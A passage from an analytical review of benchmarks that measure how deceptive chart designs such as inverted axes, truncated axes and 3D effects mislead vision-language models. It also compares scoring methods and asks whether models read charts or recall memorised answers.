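One of the three wrong options is the trap, so a model that guessed would choose it in a third of its errors. A much higher share suggests that the chart misled the model. On the charts described earlier that show totals where the question calls for rates, models chose the right answer in 28.7% of cases, the trap in 44.3%, and one of the other two wrong options in 27.0%. The trap therefore accounts for 62% of the errors.

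If guesses fall equally on all four options, the formula for accuracy implies that roughly 13.5% of the answers are guesses that landed on the trap and another 13.5% are guesses that happened to be right. Subtracting these from the trap answers and the correct answers leaves about 31% of cases in which the models were misled and 15% in which they read the chart properly. The accuracy score alone doesn't show this split, since 28.7% is close to the 25% expected from guessing.

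This method is weak because a model can choose a trap for reasons other than the misleader. The trap may be the most plausible option to someone who reads only the question, or it may contain the number printed largest. The benchmark has no faithful versions of its charts, so it can't measure how often models would choose the same option without the misleader.

A second way to find the cause of an error is to read the model's reasoning. Tonglet and colleagues asked three mid-sized open models (Qwen2VL-7B, Ovis1.6-9B and InternVL2.5-8B) to write out their steps, then manually checked the results for a random sample of 30 misleading charts. They traced 47 of 58 wrong answers to the misleader and 11 to faulty mathematical reasoning. In one case, InternVL2.5-8B had to compare how common a species was in two American states. It wrote that the darker state must have the higher value, but the map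 used an inverted colour scale. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, but in this case it matches the error.

### Why inverted scales stand out

Inverted axes produced fairly predictable errors in the ChartAttack experiments because a reader who overlooks the inversion reaches the opposite of the right conclusion. Stacking too many series lowered accuracy on PlotQA charts by 41.5 points, more than twice as much as inverting an axis. But Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues report that stacking produced the intended wrong answer only slightly more often, in 20.0% of the cases that models had first got right, against 15.6% for inverted axes. Overloaded stacks mostly make a chart hard to read, so models give a wider range of wrong answers.

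Inverted axes also stand out because being better at reading charts helped models little with them. Grouping the 19 models by their accuracy on clean charts shows the contrast with truncated axes most clearly.

| Models | Truncated axis (21 questions) | Inverted axis (26 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| The four best on clean charts | 57% | 35% |
| The other fifteen | 17% | 26% |

The four best models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-38B, led the others by about 40 points on truncated axes but only about 8 on inverted ones. The highest score on inverted axes, 46%, went to two LLaVA models that had the lowest ChartQA scores of all 19. They beat Claude by only one question, which is too small a gap to rank them, but Claude would be expected to do clearly better given its higher score on ordinary charts. The weaker models probably guessed often, while the stronger ones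 recognized the direction of the line and read it as if the axis were not inverted.

Truncated and inverted axes require different corrections. On a truncated axis, a model can get the right value by reading the number level with the top of a bar, even if it ignores where the axis starts. On an inverted axis, it has to match heights to numbers that run in the reverse of the usual order. When Tonglet and colleagues had InternVL2.5-8B extract the data from misleading charts, it produced correct tables for 17 of the 21 truncated charts and 4 of the 26 inverted ones. So the model often misread the values before it had to interpret them.

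Bendeck and Stasko tested GPT-4 at the start of 2024, soon after it began accepting images, and found that inverted axes were among the designs that misled it.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Tonglet and colleagues ran the same questions on three models from 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the original 19, is included for comparison.

| Model | Misleading | Clean | Gap in points | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
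| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.9% | 71.8% | 31.9 | 90.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.0% | 66.9% | 24.9 | 76.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 53.2% | 81.5% | 28.3 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 89.5% | 33.6 | 89.6% |

GPT-5 scored 16 points higher than Claude on misleading charts and nearly 18 points higher on clean ones, so the gap between the two sets is about the same for both models. GPT-5 still made some progress, because it lost a smaller share of its margin over guessing. Guessing would score about 26% on either set. Claude scored 46 points above that level on clean charts and 14 above it on misleading ones, a loss of about two-thirds. GPT-5's margin fell from 63 points to 30, a loss of about half. The average model of 2023 and 2024 lost almost all of its margin.

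GPT-5's score on misleading charts is also higher than the human averages on CALVI and CHARTOM. This doesn't show that GPT-5 does better than people, because its score includes the real-world charts, for which there are no human results.

Models have improved rapidly on clean charts since 2024. GPT-4's score on VLAT put it at around the 16th percentile of human test-takers. It correctly answered four of five questions about trends but only three of thirteen that required looking up an exact value. On a bar chart of countries, it misread the height of Japan's bar, which people can read easily, but correctly counted the bars shorter than Thailand's. Misleading charts distort shapes but often leave the numbers accurate, so a model that compares shapes well but reads numbers badly is poorly equipped for them.

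Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, gave newer models a modified VLAT with new charts and questions, so that the models could not have memorized the answers. They asked each question 120 times and varied the order of the options. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.7%, GPT-5.2 Pro 91.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 79.9%. Gemini and GPT each did better than the public on 47 of the 53 questions, and Claude did better on 40. The comparison is approximate because people had taken the original test. Claude got some questions wrong every time, including one about the absolute size of one segment in a stacked bar.

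Results for newer models on misleading charts are less encouraging. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B, which Zhang and colleagues used as the base for their own system, answered 45.6% of the *Misleading ChartQA* questions correctly, while guessing would give about 25%. Zhang and colleagues write that even leading models score below 50% on the benchmark. Its public release differs slightly from the published description. Seto and colleagues found 3,055 charts in it and none with dual axes. They left charts with concealed uncertainty or missing data out of their own experiment because they thought these misled only in combination with the question.

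In the ChartAttack results, Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in 2026, is in a middle group with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL. These models answered 52% to 77% of the PlotQA questions correctly on faithful charts, and their accuracy fell by 12 to 21 percentage points on misleading ones. The questions had already proved easy to corrupt, so these drops can't be compared directly with the gaps in the table above.

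None of these studies measures the accuracy gap for the strongest models of 2026. Seto and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on misleading charts, but asked them to name the design faults rather than answer questions about the data. All three did poorly, though this result doesn't show how often the charts would have led them to a wrong answer.

### Whether clean accuracy predicts robustness

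A model that reads clean charts well also tends to score higher on misleading ones. Across the original 19 models, the rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.6, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. But on average, a model that scored ten points higher on the clean charts scored only about three points higher on the misleading ones, so the gap between the two scores tended to be wider for models that were better at reading clean charts.

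ChartQA scores are a poorer guide to accuracy on misleading charts, with a rank correlation of about 0.4. Among the newer models, GPT-5 scored slightly lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ChartQA but 16 points higher on misleading charts.

The ChartAttack results also show larger losses for stronger models. On PlotQA charts, the LLaVA models scored 28% to 44% on faithful versions and lost 4 to 10 points on misleading ones. The strongest group, which included the larger InternVL-3.5 models, scored 80% to 86% on faithful versions and lost 22 to 27 points. Among the InternVL-3.5 models, the loss grew from 15.8 points with one billion parameters to 26.6 with 38 billion.

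Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues note that larger versions of a model lose more points overall on misleading charts, but generally lose a smaller share of the questions they first answered correctly. The larger drop in points does not show that larger models are easier to deceive, since, as in the map tests, models with more correct answers can lose more of them. Measured by the share lost, better chart readers are somewhat more robust.

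The relationship is loose, though, and depends on the misleader. The eight-billion-parameter version of InternVL-3.5 lost less accuracy than the four-billion version on truncated axes (3.4 points against 10.1) and dual axes (4.2 against 12.5), but more on overloaded stacks (53.1 against 47.3). In the first study, InternVL2.5-26B scored three points higher than GPT-4 on clean charts but nine points lower on misleading ones.

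## Paired charts and scores that isolate the effect of deception

When misleading and clean charts come with different questions, a model may score lower on the misleading charts partly because their questions are harder. A paired test avoids this problem by asking the same question about a misleading chart and a clean chart of the same data.

The two charts in a pair differ in one design feature, and both have the same correct answer, taken from the data table. An unfamiliar topic or a confusing question makes it harder to answer correctly about either chart, so comparing the two answers largely cancels out its effect.

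Paired charts work better for testing models than for testing people. A person who has seen the faithful chart may remember it, so experimenters often show each person only one version and compare groups. A model that receives each chart in a separate query has no memory of the other, so researchers can compare its two answers directly.

### Rating-scale pairs made for people

The four chart pairs that Tonglet and colleagues borrowed from a 2020 experiment build on earlier work with human readers. O'Brien (2017), in *Interpretations of Data in Ethical vs. Unethical Data Visualizations*, showed 256 people a bar, a line and a bubble chart, each with a paragraph of accurate text. Half saw faithful charts and half saw deceptive ones, which misled people despite the text.

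In *The Suggestive Effect of Deceptive Tactics and Titles Used in Data Visualizations*, Lauer and O'Brien (2020) added a pie chart and randomly assigned 329 people to faithful or deceptive charts with plain or exaggerated titles. The deceptive designs led people to misread all four types of chart, whether or not they had taken a course in visualization. Exaggerated titles made no significant difference.

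In a second experiment, Tonglet and colleagues gave the four pairs to their 19 models. For the home-sales charts, each model rated how much sales had risen, from 1 ("a little") to 6 ("a lot"). The researchers compared the ratings with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes in rating by size and checks whether increases outweigh decreases or the reverse. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a shift at least this lopsided if the misleader had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

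Only the truncated axes shifted the ratings significantly, with p-values of 0.007 for the bar chart and 0.006 for the line chart, compared with 0.36 for badly scaled bubbles and 0.49 for a 3D pie. On average, the misleading charts changed the models' ratings about as much as they changed people's, though the models gave slightly higher ratings overall.

Both truncated-axis results would remain significant at 0.0125, the stricter threshold that statisticians often use for four tests. But each p-value is based on 19 models' answers to a single pair of charts, so it provides little evidence about other truncated charts. The 19 models are also not fully independent, since five are versions of InternVL2.5. Tonglet and colleagues call the results preliminary.

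The rating scale also has no correct answer, so the experiment can show that a model is inconsistent but not how wrong it is. If a model's rating rises from 3 to 5, its reading of the chart has changed, but the data table doesn't show whether a 5% increase should be rated 2 or 3.

### Seven ordered answers with one correct

VisDeception, the benchmark that Mahbub and colleagues released in July 2026, gives each rating question a correct answer. It has 800 pairs, 100 for each of eight kinds of misleader, and every question has seven ordered options. For the trend of a line, the options run from "strong decrease" (1) through "no clear trend" (4) to "strong increase" (7). The options include definitions, so a moderate increase (6) is one that covers at least 25% but less than 75% of the vertical axis.

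The benchmark extends a shorter study, *The Perils of Chart Deception* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2025), which also used 800 pairs, ten models and seven-point answers, but had a simpler measure. The study counted a model as misled whenever its answer changed between the two charts, and measured the effect by how many points the answer moved.

The score measures the size of a change but ignores its direction, so a model that moves from a wrong answer to the right one counts as misled. Random variation can also look like deception, because the team used each model's default settings, under which a model may answer the same question differently on different tries. Since direction is ignored, these accidental changes add up instead of cancelling out.

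The Deception Score, the average increase in error used earlier for the map pairs, compares both answers with the correct one:

$$\text{Deception Score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(|M_i - G_i| - |O_i - G_i|\Big)$$

For pair $i$, $G_i$ is the correct option, $O_i$ is the model's answer on the faithful (original) chart, and $M_i$ is its answer on the misleading chart. $N$ is the number of pairs. Suppose the correct option is 3 and the model chooses 4 on the faithful chart and 6 on the misleading one. Its error grows from one step to three, so the pair adds $3 - 1 = 2$.

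A positive score means that the misleading charts made the answers worse on average. Random variation of the same kind on both charts raises the error as often as it lowers it, so its effect on the score tends towards zero over many pairs. This is the score's main advantage over counting changed answers.

The paper gives conflicting counts. It describes 800 pairs, or 1,600 images, but its results section gives the number of pairs as 1,600. Ten models answering questions about 1,600 images produce 16,000 answers, and a second round to test a remedy brings the total to 32,000, the figure in the abstract, but the introduction and conclusion give 48,000. The methods section lists three InternVL 3.5 models that are missing from the results and omits Qwen3-VL-32B, which is in them. The scores are more consistent, since each model's overall score equals the average of its eight category scores,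 as it should if every category has 100 pairs.

### Inverted axes dominate the results

The table averages the Deception Scores of the ten models for each kind of misleader and shows the range.

| Misleader | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted axis | 1.85 | 0.18 | 2.61 |
| Chart type that does not suit the data | 0.57 | −0.17 | 1.80 |
| Bubbles out of proportion | 0.27 | −0.26 | 0.62 |
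| Truncated axis | 0.26 | −0.09 | 0.66 |
| Map colours | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.41 |
| Stretched or flattened chart | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.30 |
| Dual axis | 0.05 | −0.17 | 0.25 |
| 3D pie or donut | 0.03 | −0.06 | 0.09 |

Inverted axes account for 57% of the total across the eight categories. Eight models scored between 1.97 and 2.61 on inverted axes, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.39 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.18. Over 100 pairs, a score of 0.18 means 18 extra steps of error. Four or five complete reversals of a moderate trend would produce that much error.

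Inverted axes score so high partly because they can move an answer a long way. A model that ignores the inversion mistakes a moderate increase (option 6) for a moderate decrease (option 2), an error of four steps. The error is six steps for a strong trend and two for a slight one. A category score of 2 could therefore mean that a model reversed every slight trend or half of the moderate ones. Truncated axes can't raise the error as much. When the correct answer is option 3, as it is for the football revenues described earlier, exaggeration can add at most four steps.

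The wording of the options may also explain why stretched and flattened charts had so little effect. A line that rises across half of the vertical axis still does so after the chart is stretched, so a model can choose the right option from the line's endpoints without judging its slope. A question about how fast the line rises might show a larger effect.

The low score for 3D charts applies only to pies and donuts. In the ChartAttack experiments, a 3D effect on bar charts lowered accuracy by tens of percentage points. The 3D pie that Tonglet and colleagues tested also had no significant effect on models, though Lauer and O'Brien found that their pie misled people.

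Leaving out inverted axes changes how the models compare.

| Model | Overall score | Score without inverted axes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.099 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.109 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.251 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.323 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.422 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 0.502 | 0.29 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.530 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.561 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.621 | 0.41 |
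| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.638 | 0.43 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score is less than a third of Gemma 3's, but the two are level on charts without inverted axes, so Gemini's advantage over Gemma comes from noticing that an axis runs the wrong way. In the 2025 study, Mahbub and colleagues read Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations for 100 inverted charts and found that it identified the inversion in 79. None of the five open models identified the inversion. GPT-4o scores about three times as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro even on charts without inverted axes, so Gemini's advantage over GPT-4o doesn't come only from noticing inversions.

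Small differences between scores may be due to chance. If the contributions of individual pairs had a standard deviation of 1.5 steps, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error in the average) would be about 0.05 for a score based on 800 pairs and 0.15 for one based on 100. The gap of 0.01 between the two Gemini models would then be too small to distinguish from chance, and a category score of 0.2 would be hard to distinguish from zero.

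### Why a significant shift can be harmless

Mahbub and colleagues also ran a Wilcoxon test for each model and category. The results often don't match the Deception Scores. GPT-4o's answers shifted significantly on stretched and flattened charts (p = 0.03), but its Deception Score for them was only 0.02. On charts of an unsuitable type, its score was 0.50, a considerable increase in error, but the shift was not significant (p = 0.47).

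The Wilcoxon test checks whether answers tend to move in one direction along the scale, regardless of which answer is correct, whereas the Deception Score checks whether they move away from the correct answer in either direction.

The Wilcoxon test can miss an effect of inverted axes that the Deception Score captures. Suppose a model correctly reads five charts showing a moderate increase and five showing a moderate decrease, but reverses every trend when the axes are inverted. Five answers fall from 6 to 2 and five rise from 2 to 6. These changes cancel out, so the Wilcoxon test detects no shift. The Deception Score is 4 because every answer is wrong by four steps.

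Conversely, the test can show a highly significant shift that does no harm on average. Suppose the correct option is always 3, and a misleading design moves 12 of a model's 100 answers up by one step. Six move from 3 to 4 and become wrong, while six move from 2 to 3 and become right, so the Deception Score is zero. But all 12 answers move in the same direction. If each direction were equally likely, the chance of that would be about 1 in 2,000.

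Claude Haiku 4.5's results on 3D pies and donuts fit this pattern. The shift was significant (p = 0.001), but the Deception Score was 0. Qwen3-VL-2B's shift on badly scaled bubbles was even more significant (p = 0.000003), but its score was −0.26, meaning its answers were closer to the truth on the misleading charts. This can happen when a model tends to underestimate differences and the design exaggerates them.

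Across all models and categories, 42 of the 78 tests Mahbub and colleagues could run were significant. Chance alone would produce about four, so the misleading designs clearly changed the models' answers. The tests are less useful for identifying which designs mislead the models most.

The 2025 study, which relied on these tests, found different results for some misleaders. Changing a chart's aspect ratio (its width relative to its height) produced significant shifts for nine of ten models, compared with only one of ten in VisDeception. VisDeception stretches half of these charts and flattens the other half, so shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in the test. But the Deception Scores are also low, which suggests that the effect is small.

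Gemini 2.5 Pro had a strongly significant shift on truncated axes in 2025 (p = 0.000000007) but no significant shift in VisDeception (p = 0.79). Cancellation can't explain this change, because truncated axes always exaggerate differences. VisDeception is newer and has more kinds of truncation, and its charts or questions may have been easier for Gemini to read correctly. A model's apparent resistance to one misleader can therefore depend heavily on how researchers build the pairs.

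### What an average of zero can hide

The Deception Score can also miss the effect of a misleading design, because positive and negative contributions cancel in the average. In the pair that contributed 2, the correct option was 3, and the model answered 4 for the faithful chart and 6 for the misleading one. If the correct option in a second pair is also 3, and the model chooses 5 for the faithful chart and 3 for the misleading one, its error falls from two steps to zero and the pair contributes −2. The average over both pairs is then 0, the same as for a model whose answers never change, although the misleading design changed the answer in both pairs.

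Reporting increases and decreases in error separately would show that the error rose on one of these two pairs and fell on the other.

As in the map tests, a model can also appear robust because it already does badly on faithful charts. If the correct option is 3 and the model chooses 7 on the faithful chart, its error is four steps, the largest possible. The misleading chart can then only leave the error unchanged or reduce it. More generally, one pair can add at most

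$$\max(G - 1,\; 7 - G) - |O - G|.$$

Each step of error on the faithful chart therefore lowers the maximum by one.

The CHARTOM pairs show a similar effect in real accuracy figures. The five models that lost less than 20 points on the misleading charts each answered fewer than 40% of the questions correctly on the faithful charts.

In VisDeception, Qwen3-VL-2B scored exactly 0 on both truncated and dual axes, and the paper gives no test result for either. A Wilcoxon test has nothing to rank when no answer changes, so the model probably gave the same answer to both charts in every pair. It may have read them all correctly, or it may have chosen the same option regardless of the chart. It scored 2.57 on inverted axes, so it does respond to the direction of a line. Its average error on faithful charts would help show whether it read the truncated and dual-axis pairs correctly. Mahbub and colleagues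 say the Deception Score should appear with the error on each kind of chart, but their results tables contain only the score.

The score also weights every step equally. If the true trend is a slight increase (option 5), a model that reports a strong increase (7) is two steps off, and so is one that reports a slight decrease (3). Reversing the trend would usually be worse for someone making a decision than exaggerating it.

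The score also doesn't measure the direction of the errors. A truncated axis should make differences look larger, but the score also rises if the truncation leads a model to underestimate them. A high score shows that the design harmed the answers, but a researcher has to check the direction of the errors to know whether the chart deceived the model as expected or was hard for it to read.

### Counting correct answers that turn wrong

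Another way to use pairs is to take only the questions a model answers correctly on the faithful chart and count how many it gets wrong on the misleading one. This excludes questions the model could not answer even on the faithful chart.

The totals given earlier for CHARTOM's 28 multiple-choice pairs allow this calculation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 28 correct answers to 15, so 13 of the 28 (46%) turned wrong. GPT-4o fell from 26 to 8, so between 18 and 20 of its 26 correct answers (69% to 77%) turned wrong, depending on how many of the two questions it first missed are among the eight it later answered correctly.

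Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues use a stricter version that counts only changes to the wrong answer the attacker planned. On PlotQA charts, 11.2% of initially correct answers changed to the planned answer, compared with only 1.7% of initially wrong answers. The attack mostly worked on questions the models could otherwise answer, as one would expect if the design caused the change. The strict count misses most of the harm because it leaves out the many unplanned errors described earlier.

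The same measure can show whether a second misleader adds anything to the first. In a small experiment with InternVL-3.5-14B, a 3D effect lowered accuracy on vertical bar charts from 85.7% to 55.6%. Also drawing the bars at the wrong heights did not change accuracy, but the share of initially correct answers that changed to the planned wrong answer rose from 11.1% to 14.8%. These percentages fit a sample of 63 questions with 54 initially correct answers, so the rise amounts to two extra answers and could easily be due to chance.

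Counting lost correct answers has its own weakness, because it treats lucky guesses as knowledge. A model that guesses among seven options gets some faithful charts right, then gets 86% of those wrong on the misleading version, even if the design doesn't affect it. The next table compares four imaginary models on charts with inverted axes, assuming correct answers are spread evenly over the seven options.

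| Imaginary model | Average error on faithful charts | Deception Score | Correct answers that turn wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every chart correctly | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Always chooses option 4 | 1.71 | 0 | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 2.29 | 0 on average | 86% |
| Reads faithful charts correctly but ignores the inversion | 0 | 3.43 | 86% |

The guesser looks as robust as the perfect reader on the Deception Score, but as easy to deceive as the model that ignores the inversion when measured by the share of correct answers that become wrong. The model that always chooses option 4 matches the perfect reader on both measures, and only the error on faithful charts distinguishes the two.

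Researchers could also detect guessing by asking each question about the faithful chart twice. If a model loses 30% of its correct answers on the second try, then a loss of 35% on the misleading chart is mostly noise. The same check would show how much of a change in rating comes from the model's inconsistency.

### Whether larger models are harder to deceive

Mahbub and colleagues conclude that larger models are not consistently more robust. Their best evidence is the Qwen3-VL family, whose models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters have overall Deception Scores of 0.251, 0.561, 0.638 and 0.621. Lower scores are better, so the smallest model did best and the largest did almost as badly as the 8-billion-parameter model, which did worst.

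The smallest model is weak evidence for this claim because poor chart reading may explain part of its low score. Among the other three, the pattern depends on a single category. On charts of an unsuitable type, such as a line joining unrelated categories, scores rise from 0.34 for the 4-billion model to 1.58 and 1.80 for the larger two. Averaged over the other seven categories, scores fall steadily with size:

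| Model | All eight categories | Without unsuitable chart types |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.561 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.638 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.621 | 0.45 |

Larger models seem to do modestly better on most misleaders but worse on one, the unsuitable chart type. The questions about it test whether a model reports a trend in data that can't have one. A larger model may be better at describing the direction of a line but no better at detecting that the categories have no natural order. This would raise its error on the misleading charts, though the scores alone aren't enough to confirm the explanation.

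Using a larger model doesn't solve the problem of inverted axes either. The 32-billion-parameter model still scored 2.11 on them, compared with 2.61 for the 4-billion-parameter model, a small difference for eight times as many parameters.

The two Gemini models show that low scores are possible, but we can learn little from them about the effect of model size because Google doesn't publish their parameter counts. Flash, the lighter of the two, scored about as low as Pro. In the 2025 study, Mahbub and colleagues suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro did well because of its advanced reasoning, and its frequent mentions of the inverted axis support this. But the models also differ in training data and visual encoders, so the comparison can't show that reasoning was the cause.

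The evidence therefore supports only the claim that making a model larger does not reliably protect it from every misleader. It does not show that more capable models are as easy to deceive as weaker ones, since the two best scores belong to strong models, and Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues found that larger versions of a model generally lose a smaller share of their correct answers. VisDeception's ten models date from 2024 and 2025, so it cannot show whether later models are still misled by inverted axes.

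## Reading the image or recalling the answer

Prior knowledge, the facts a multimodal model learned in training, complicates tests of deception. It can give the model the right answer when a misleading chart shows familiar facts, but can also lead it to a wrong answer when an accurate image shows something unfamiliar.

### Four combinations of design and content

A test might use a chart that shows the populations of China and South Korea as two dots on a vertical scale, with the question "According to the chart, which country has more people?" The misleading version inverts the axis, and the unfamiliar version swaps the two populations.

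| | Familiar content | Unfamiliar content |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful design | China's dot is higher. Reading and recall both give China, which is right. | South Korea's dot is higher. Reading gives South Korea, which is right, but recall gives China. |
| Misleading design | China's dot is lower. Careless reading gives South Korea, but recall gives China, which is right. | China's dot is higher. Careless reading and recall both give China, which is wrong. |

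When a chart has both an inverted axis and swapped populations, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model misread the axis or ignored the chart.

A paired test doesn't remove the effect of recall, because both charts in a pair show the same facts. Suppose a model answers a share $m$ of the questions from memory and reads the chart for the rest. When it reads a chart with an inverted axis, it gets a share $d$ of the answers wrong, and it makes no other mistakes. If the content is familiar, its accuracy falls from 1 on the faithful charts to $1-(1-m)d$ on the misleading ones, a drop of

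$$(1-m)\,d.$$

If the charts show invented countries, the model has nothing to recall and its accuracy drops by $d$. With $m = 0.5$ and $d = 0.6$, accuracy would fall from 100% to 40% on invented content but only to 70% on familiar content, so a test using familiar content would show only half of the misleader's effect.

### What GPT-4o answered without the chart

Tonglet and colleagues looked for this protection in their 42 questions about real misleading charts, on which models had scored higher than on charts of invented data. They found 22 that someone could answer from world knowledge and reworded them slightly to make sense without the chart. GPT-4o answered 17 of the 22 correctly with the chart (77%) and 11 without it (50%).

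Some of the 11 correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since each question had three or four options. If GPT-4o guessed whenever it didn't know, a score of 50% means it knew between a quarter and a third of the answers. With only 22 questions, chance could move the score by about 20 points in either direction. The chart still seems to have helped, despite its misleading design.

Tonglet and colleagues caution against relying on this protection. Their real charts date from 2022 or earlier, and the leading models they tested were trained on later data. In practice, charts often show data too recent for a model to have seen, such as last week's infections or last night's votes, so it would have little to recall.

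### Maps with the wrong names and values

MAPWise, the choropleth benchmark introduced earlier, includes an experiment that makes prior knowledge useless or wrong. The benchmark's maps show real economic, health and population statistics, and experts wrote the questions from 43 templates. One question asks how many states bordering Canada have a lower value than New Mexico, which takes some geography as well as map reading.

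Models made many errors even on the ordinary maps. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report that GPT-4o, given labelled maps of India, correctly answered 71.5% of yes-or-no questions and 35.5% of counting questions, compared with 97.0% and 80.0% for people.

The team took 240 questions about 90 of the American maps and altered the maps in three ways. On maps with invented names, Alabama became "Aquilis" and Arkansas became "Davina", and the prompt included a dictionary of the new names. On maps with shuffled names, real names appeared in the wrong places, so Alabama carried Montana's label, but each place kept its value. On maps with jumbled values, the values moved between states while the names stayed in place. The team worked out new answers where necessary.

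The table gives scores in percent. For questions that ask for one state or a list, the score is the share of the correct states that the model named.

| Model and map | Yes or no | One state | Count | Range of values | List of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, original | 59.2 | 35.4 | 20.0 | 35.4 | 60.2 |
| Invented names | 53.1 | 24.0 | 11.1 | 35.4 | 38.3 |
| Shuffled names | 63.3 | 25.0 | 22.2 | 37.5 | 25.7 |
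| Jumbled values | 53.1 | 30.2 | 31.1 | 40.6 | 45.4 |
| Idefics2, original | 55.1 | 31.3 | 13.3 | 30.2 | 47.8 |
| Invented names | 46.9 | 0.0 | 8.9 | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| Shuffled names | 53.1 | 12.5 | 13.3 | 25.0 | 14.0 |
| Jumbled values | 32.7 | 14.6 | 11.1 | 24.0 | 43.9 |
| InternLM-XComposer2, original | 46.9 | 13.5 | 28.9 | 14.6 | 40.8 |
| Invented names | 53.1 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 8.3 | 9.9 |
| Shuffled names | 55.1 | 10.4 | 15.6 | 13.5 | 15.3 |
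| Jumbled values | 42.9 | 13.5 | 15.6 | 6.3 | 30.8 |

The table leaves out the paper's GPT-4o results because they appear to contain an error. In 22 of 24 cases, GPT-4o's score is almost exactly two points above Gemini's, which is very unlikely for two separate models. None of GPT-4o's counting scores correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 45, although all the other models' counting scores do.

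With about 48 questions of each type, changes of five or ten points may be due to chance. The largest drops came on questions whose answer is the name of a state. When the names were shuffled, Gemini's score on lists fell from 60.2% to 25.7%, but its scores on yes-or-no, counting and range questions rose slightly. Gemini seems to have read the colours about as well as before but given the wrong names. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues conclude that when models had to answer with the altered names, they often relied on internal knowledge or made names up.

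Results with invented names are weaker evidence of recall than results with shuffled names. A model has to look up each invented name in a dictionary, and the two open models' scores of zero on questions about one state may only show that they couldn't do this. Shuffled names need no lookup because they are ordinary state names printed on the map. If the label "Montana" is in Alabama's place and a model still lists Montana among the states bordering Canada, it probably relied on its memory of the real map.

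Jumbling the values comes closest to testing whether models had memorised the statistics. Averaged over the five types of question, Gemini's score barely changed, from 42.0% to 40.1%, while Idefics2's fell by about 10 points and InternLM-XComposer2's by about 7. Part of those drops may be because neighbouring states often have similar values, and jumbling breaks up the resulting patches of colour, which could make a map harder to read. Few models are likely to have memorised figures such as each state's weekly allocation of COVID-19 vaccines anyway. The experiment gives better evidence that models rely on memorised geography than on memorised data.

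In their NAACL conference slides for *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Advanced Map Queries*, Mukhopadhyay, Rajgaria and colleagues (2025) wrote that models "sometimes" really see the map.

### Published charts with new data

Benchmark charts come from public sources, so a model may have seen them, and even their questions and answers, during training. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Chartographer* by changing the chart's numbers while keeping its appearance and the question the same.

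The researchers began with 440 questions about 321 charts from three benchmarks: ChartQA, CharXiv (figures from scientific papers) and ChartMuseum (a varied set that includes maps, timelines and infographics). GPT-5.2 turned each chart into a data table and a program that draws it. The model then compared the redrawn chart with the original and revised its work up to five times, and human reviewers judged the difficult cases. A second program produced ten new sets of data for each chart, changing rankings and trends as well as individual values. A third program calculated the right answer from each new table.

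The team also tested models on the rebuilt chart with its original data. This controls for the changes in fonts, colours and sharpness that come from redrawing a chart, which could affect accuracy on their own. The table shows the average accuracy of nine commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Benchmark | Original chart | Rebuilt, same data | Rebuilt, new data |
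|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 91.6% | 92.2% | 88.6% |
| CharXiv | 59.2% | 65.0% | 61.6% |
| ChartMuseum | 56.7% | 57.1% | 44.7% |

Rebuilding the charts did not lower accuracy on average, and changing their data made little difference on ChartQA. Scores there would have fallen sharply with the new data if models had been relying on memorised answers. On ChartMuseum, new data lowered accuracy by 12 points.

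Average accuracy can understate how often new data makes a model fail, because newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones. Jiang and colleagues therefore also separately measured accuracy on the questions each model had answered correctly on the original chart. With new data, accuracy on these questions across all 15 models, including six open ones, was 90% for ChartQA, 63% for CharXiv and 51% for ChartMuseum.

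These figures make the effect of new data look larger than it is. By the team's counts, the models also got about 22% of these ChartMuseum questions wrong on the rebuilt chart, which kept the original data. Lucky guesses and sensitivity to small visual details could cause this. Nearly half of the apparent failure to cope with new data on ChartMuseum therefore occurs without any new data. The share is also nearly half for CharXiv and ChartQA.

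The wrong answers are better evidence about recall. Jiang and colleagues call an answer stale if the model repeats its answer to the original chart and that answer is now wrong, and noisy if the model gives a different wrong answer. For commercial models on ChartMuseum, 9.4% of answers were stale and 32.7% were noisy, so about 22% of the errors were stale. For open models, the share was about 27%. On ChartQA, only 0.5% of the commercial models' answers were stale.

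In one stale case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the longest-lasting "time waster" on a chart of activities across a lifetime. It correctly chose watching television on the original chart. It chose television again on a version with new data, and its explanation fit the original chart better than the new one. The model may have recalled the original answer, but it could also have missed the change because the shapes in the two charts were similar.

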